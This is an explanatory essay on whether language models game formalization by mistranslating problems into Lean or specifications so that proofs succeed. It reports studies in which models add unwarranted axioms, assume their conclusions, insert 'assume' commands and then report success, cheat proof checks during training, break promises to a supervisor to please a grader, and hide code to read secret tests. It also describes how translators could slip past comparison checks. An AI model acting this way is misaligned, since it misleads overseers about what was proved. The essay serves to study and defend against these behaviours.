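If developers reward a model for successful proofs, the model may start to favor provable statements in its first drafts. It may be hard to tell whether the model has acquired a habit or a goal.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) defines formalization gaming by its effect rather than by motive. A translation counts as gaming if it is unfaithful and its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. A mistranslation that blocks the proof does not count, because it shows only a lack of skill. Gaming defined this way is much easier to study than intent, but a confirmed case could have any of the three causes.

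### Retrying until a proof succeeds

*LeanSide* (2026) provides a clear example of selection. The system translates students' written proofs into Lean one step at a time, and its prompt tells the model to preserve mistakes. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that made the matrix sizes incompatible. Lean could not compile a faithful translation, so the system kept revising until it had a version that compiled, which removed the student's mistake.

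A retry loop can have the same effect on whole problems. Suppose that about 2% of a model's translations are wrong but provable, as in Lin and colleagues' joint-proof test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts produces such a translation is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6% for 3 attempts and 64% for 50.

The system stops at its first success, so the harm depends on how often a faithful translation also leads to a proof. If each attempt has probability *w* of producing a wrong but provable translation, and probability *f* of producing a faithful translation and a successful proof, then a share *w*/(*w* + *f*) of the successes will be wrong.

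| Chance per attempt of a faithful translation with a proof | Chance of some success within 50 attempts | Share of successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 17% |
| 1% | 78% | 67% |
| 0% | 64% | 100% |

In the last row, the conclusion does not follow from the text, so no faithful translation can lead to a proof, and any proof found by retrying must come from a mistranslation. These are also the questions on which an overseer most needs the check to fail.

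Real attempts are not independent. Retrying would make no difference if a model always misread the same 2% of problems and never the others, but translations do vary between runs. Kim and colleagues report that a premise beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly" was translated as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. A system should therefore record how many translations it tried, because a proof that succeeds only on the forty-seventh translation deserves more suspicion than one that succeeds on the first.

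### Testing two models for gaming

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 under four conditions on 303 logic problems written in English, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each model had to define its own predicates, write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, and prove the theorem or its negation. No library of reviewed definitions constrained the translation.

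| Condition | The model's task |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Translate and prove in a single pass, and answer true, false or uncertain |
| Directed | Prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with "true" as the target and once with "false" |
| Nudged | The same as directed, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and no example of reporting failure |
| Two-stage | Translate without proving anything, then prove the fixed translation in a separate step |

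Each condition ran three times, and the model had up to three attempts per stage to produce code that Lean accepted.

In the single-pass conditions, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the code, but the models did not seem to exploit their control over the translation. At baseline they answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When they had to prove the wrong answer, they usually reported failure.

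The directed and nudged conditions come close to testing whether a model changes its translation to reach a target answer. If a model can prove both "true" and "false" for the same problem, either the premises contradict each other or the model has changed its translation. This happened on 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition. Eight FOLIO problems were faulty, mostly because their premises were contradictory. With those excluded, DeepSeek-R1 had no such cases and GPT-5 had four, all in the nudged condition. On Multi-LogiEval, 3 to 11 problems were affected. Those results are harder to interpret because some of the questions were ambiguous, but a language model acting as judge attributed 27 of the proofs to unfaithful translation.

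The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also examined 124 wrong definite answers from the single-pass conditions and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. This is strange, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should not give a wrong answer. The benchmark's answer may have been wrong, the wording may have allowed two readings, the model may have reported something other than what it proved, or the judge may have missed an error. The 95 cases are therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than they appear.

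The hint may have had a small effect. The judge found unfaithful translations behind 17 of 49 (35%) wrong answers in the nudged condition and 12 of 75 (16%) in the other two single-pass conditions. Kim and colleagues report no evidence of systematic gaming in single-pass generation, which seems a fair reading of their data.

### Added axioms in the two-stage design

The two-stage design was supposed to prevent the model from adjusting the translation to suit the proof. The first stage produced the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. The second stage received that code, the English text, and an instruction not to change the axioms or the theorem.

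GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these involved faulty problems, which left 105 to analyse. In 59 of them, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove, as if it had answered the question about Dana by adding the axiom InLab(dana). Another 17 additions were common knowledge that the text did not state, 13 were inventions, and 12 made the axioms contradictory. The judge considered two of the remaining four to be mistranslations and two to be faithful. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once.

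GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it got stuck. The 105 additions came from 88 problems, and on 73 of those it added an axiom in some runs but not others. On these 73, runs with an addition took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

The experiment's design also pushed the model toward producing a proof. The second stage had to replace the placeholder with a proof, its only worked example was a success, and it could not send a bad translation back. The theorem stated the problem's conclusion as written, even when that conclusion did not follow from the premises, so sometimes a faithful translation could not be proved. The model could still answer "uncertain", but on FOLIO it did so less often than at baseline, and the share of its definite answers that were correct fell from 94% to about 71%. Most of its wrong answers there were on problems whose correct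 answer was "uncertain".

### Case 177

DeepSeek-R1's errors lay in the translation itself. Case 177, from FOLIO, shows how this differs from what GPT-5 did. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, which took place in Tokyo. Most readers would connect the two without noticing, but Lean needs a rule that links a place to an event held there:

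HeldIn(event, place) ∧ WonMostAt(country, place) → WonMostAt(country, event)

The text does not state this rule. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate in its translation, so it could not derive the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, and Lean accepted the proof. But GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", apparently because the axiom was illegitimate. The benchmark's answer was "true", so GPT-5's answer counted as a mistake.

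DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about Tokyo as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics". This is identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. The model answered "true", which was correct. It had written in its reasoning that reading the premise this way "would make the theorem trivial".

An overseer who checked the answer, ran Lean again or compared the two stages would have found nothing wrong with DeepSeek-R1's work, and the judge missed the problem too. All the visible signs of trouble were in GPT-5's work, although its translation of the premise was the faithful one.

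Case 177 fits the definition of gaming, because a faithful translation would not have allowed the proof. It is much less clear whether the gaming was strategic. The model predicted the effect of its reading, but that doesn't establish that it chose the reading for that effect. A person who says that a country "won the most medals in Tokyo" almost certainly means at the Games, so one could argue that DeepSeek-R1 interpreted the sentence more accurately than GPT-5 did. The assumption was still a problem, because DeepSeek-R1 made it inside the translation, where nobody would see it, instead of stating it as a separate rule that an auditor could accept or reject.

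Case 41 is harder to excuse. The question concerned a design *by* Max, but DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a design that Max *adores*. Its reasoning acknowledged the substitution and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but the model answered "true". The correct answer was "false", and the judge missed this error as well. This was a poor strategy if the model was trying to get the right answer. It looks more like confusion, or a preference for any finished proof over an honest "uncertain".

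### How far these results go

The important groups in this study are small. Only 29 of the wrong answers from the single-pass conditions involved translations the judge considered unfaithful. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms. They examined only a sample of the correct answers, so there may be more cases like 177. They also did not test pressure stronger than the nudge, and the models had little to gain from a successful proof.

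DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and today's models are much better at both translation and proof. Nobody seems to have rerun the four conditions with current models. Better models may make fewer accidental errors, but they may also be better at predicting which translation will make a proof easy.

Two later studies of software suggest how newer models behave. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a security project that used GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8. When an agent in that project could not prove some of the required properties, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After the agent's instructions were changed to ban such commands, it began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. The project's developer could not simply ban exclusions too, because some code legitimately has to be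 outside the proof.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix 500 real software problems, write its own specification for each problem and prove that the fix met the specification. Where the fix failed the hidden tests, 92% of the specifications also failed an audit by language models. Where the fix passed, about 51% did. Bad specifications were therefore more common where an overseer most needed good ones. A model that mistranslated strategically would produce this pattern, but honest confusion explains it at least as well, since a model that misunderstands a problem will probably get both the fix and the specification wrong. In a separate test of specification writing, the most common fault was also mundane, with the model specifying only some of the functions involved.

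### Whether training could supply a motive

Training might give a model a reason to mistranslate. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs that a grader, usually automatic, scores highly. The model may learn to do what the task's designers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two behaviors look identical as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another learned the reverse. The copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise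 a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that meant going against the company's leaders. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models false beliefs about harmless coding style preferences, such as whether the grader preferred single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. The trend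 was clear on some tasks but not on others.

A translator with this disposition would have an incentive to choose a provable translation over a faithful one if it were rewarded in training for accepted proofs. This is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks involved translation into a formal language. The o3 versions also had no safety training, unlike the models people use. But Højmark and colleagues cite a similar problem in a newer, finished model. In an evaluation by the research group METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests.

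Other evidence comes from formal tasks, but it is weaker evidence of motive. In the planning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on the planner's success alone made unfaithful translations more common. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of a model that writes Lean proofs rose sharply around the 80th training step. The automatic checks made sure that the code compiled and that the theorem's own text was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem and had learned to cheat by doing so.

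On 1,024 training problems, 97.6% of this model's proofs passed the old checks, but only 27.9% passed a stricter check for cheating. The developers repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. Sixteen steps later, 68.6% of the proofs passed the old checks and 48.7% passed the stricter one. Many more proofs were now honest, but about a fifth still passed only because the old checks were weak. Selection during training is enough to explain these results, whether or not the model ever represented cheating as a goal.

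Developers can also change the reward to favor proving the right theorem over finishing a proof. *AIProver* (2026) gives a model 0.90 for a finished proof of the right theorem, 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right theorem, and 0.30 for a finished proof of the wrong one. This removes the incentive to prove something easier, as long as the check for a matching theorem works. A model that could get the wrong theorem past that check would receive 0.90 for it.

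### What researchers have not observed

No published study seems to have documented a model choosing an unfaithful translation to advance its own goal. GPT-5's added axioms look like a reaction to failed proofs, and they were easy to find. The agent in the security project misreported what it had proved, which is serious, but it was apparently trying to finish its assigned task. Case 177 comes closest to a hidden and convenient choice, but an innocent explanation fits it well.

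This is only weak evidence that strategic mistranslation doesn't happen. The judge missed DeepSeek-R1's errors in both cases above, and a model trying to escape notice would presumably be harder to catch. But the fact that models cheat in other settings doesn't establish that they mistranslate strategically.

Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents that differed only in which answer the grader favored, then have both copies translate the same rules. Honest errors should be about equally common in both copies and favor neither answer. If the first drafts shifted toward whichever answer the grader favored, carelessness could not explain the shift.

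### Fixing the statement first

When a person writes the formal statement in advance, the model can't weaken it and may also do better work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the 500 software problems on its own, and writing its own specification made almost no difference. When it received a correct specification, it solved about 95%. However, the system that prepared the correct specifications had seen the correct fix for each problem, which an overseer usually won't have.

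The fixed text also has to keep its meaning. The model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* left the theorem's text unchanged but cheated in the surrounding code. A check therefore has to cover everything the statement depends on, as comparator's check does.

Errors can still enter through any translation the model still does, such as that of each day's records, and through the person's own mistakes, which a model has reason to search for when they serve its goal. Lin and colleagues give the example of a problem asking for all real numbers *x* with *x*² = 4. If the formal version leaves a blank for the answer, a model can fill it with "the set of all *x* with *x*² = 4". Lean accepts this even though the model has solved nothing, and models in training learn to exploit the gap. Lin and colleagues closed it for their own prover by letting it propose new answers only when they were whole numbers or decimals.

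### Hiding the desired answer

A translator can't skew its errors toward the answer someone wants if it doesn't know what that answer is. Some evidence suggests that hiding the desired answer isn't always necessary. Lin and colleagues had three small translation models formalize each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. Their test flagged about as many unfaithful statements with the wrong answer as with the correct one. But these models had no incentive to favor either answer, and the test detects only some kinds of error.

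The results for software are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues tried to keep specifications from copying the bugs in faulty code by having the models interpret the requirement before they saw the code. Across three models and 2,709 attempts, the number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680. The models still saw the code in the second step, so their specifications could still copy its bugs.

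Models write fewer provable specifications when the code is completely hidden. On correct programs, the verifier could prove 18% of the specifications written by models that saw both the requirement and the code, but only 9% when the body of the code was hidden, since many details of a proof depend on how the program works. To address this, one model could write the requirement without seeing the code, and another could add the details the proof needs without being able to change the requirement.

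Hiding the user's preferred answer prevents the model from flattering the user, but it won't stop a model that has its own reason to favor a translation that puts Dana in the lab. A capable model can often work out which answer each possible translation would give.

### Separating translation from proof and comparing them

In the two-stage experiment, a simple program compared the code from the two stages and found every axiom GPT-5 had added. A system that rejected all such changes would have correctly recorded those 107 cases as failed proofs. This check needs no judgment about meaning, so there is little reason not to use it.

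But the comparison can't reveal an error that was there from the start, as in Case 177. If the same model does both jobs, it can also choose a translation because it will be easy to prove. Using a different model for the translation would help unless the two models shared a misreading or, in this case, a goal.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the original program, its translation, the specification and every addition made for the proof, along with the evidence for each addition. These records don't prevent mistranslation, but they let a reviewer later inspect formulas that no one was likely to read when the model wrote them.

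A stronger comparison uses two opposing checks. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents write formal models of real software. They expected the agents to game any single check, for instance by loosening a model until it matched every recorded run of the program. They therefore required each model both to allow what the program really does and to rule out invalid states. The system found 249 bugs in 48 programs and reproduced each one by running the actual code, so none of them could be an artifact of a distorted model, though a distorted model could still have caused the system to miss other bugs.

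The same approach works for the escort rule. A person could require the formula to allow an escorted contractor in the canteen and to forbid an unescorted contractor in the lab. The reversed formula would fail both tests. But someone other than the translator has to choose the cases, and a translator that knew them could satisfy each one and make its error in a case that isn't tested. For example, a formula with an extra exception for weekends would pass unless one of the cases fell on a weekend.
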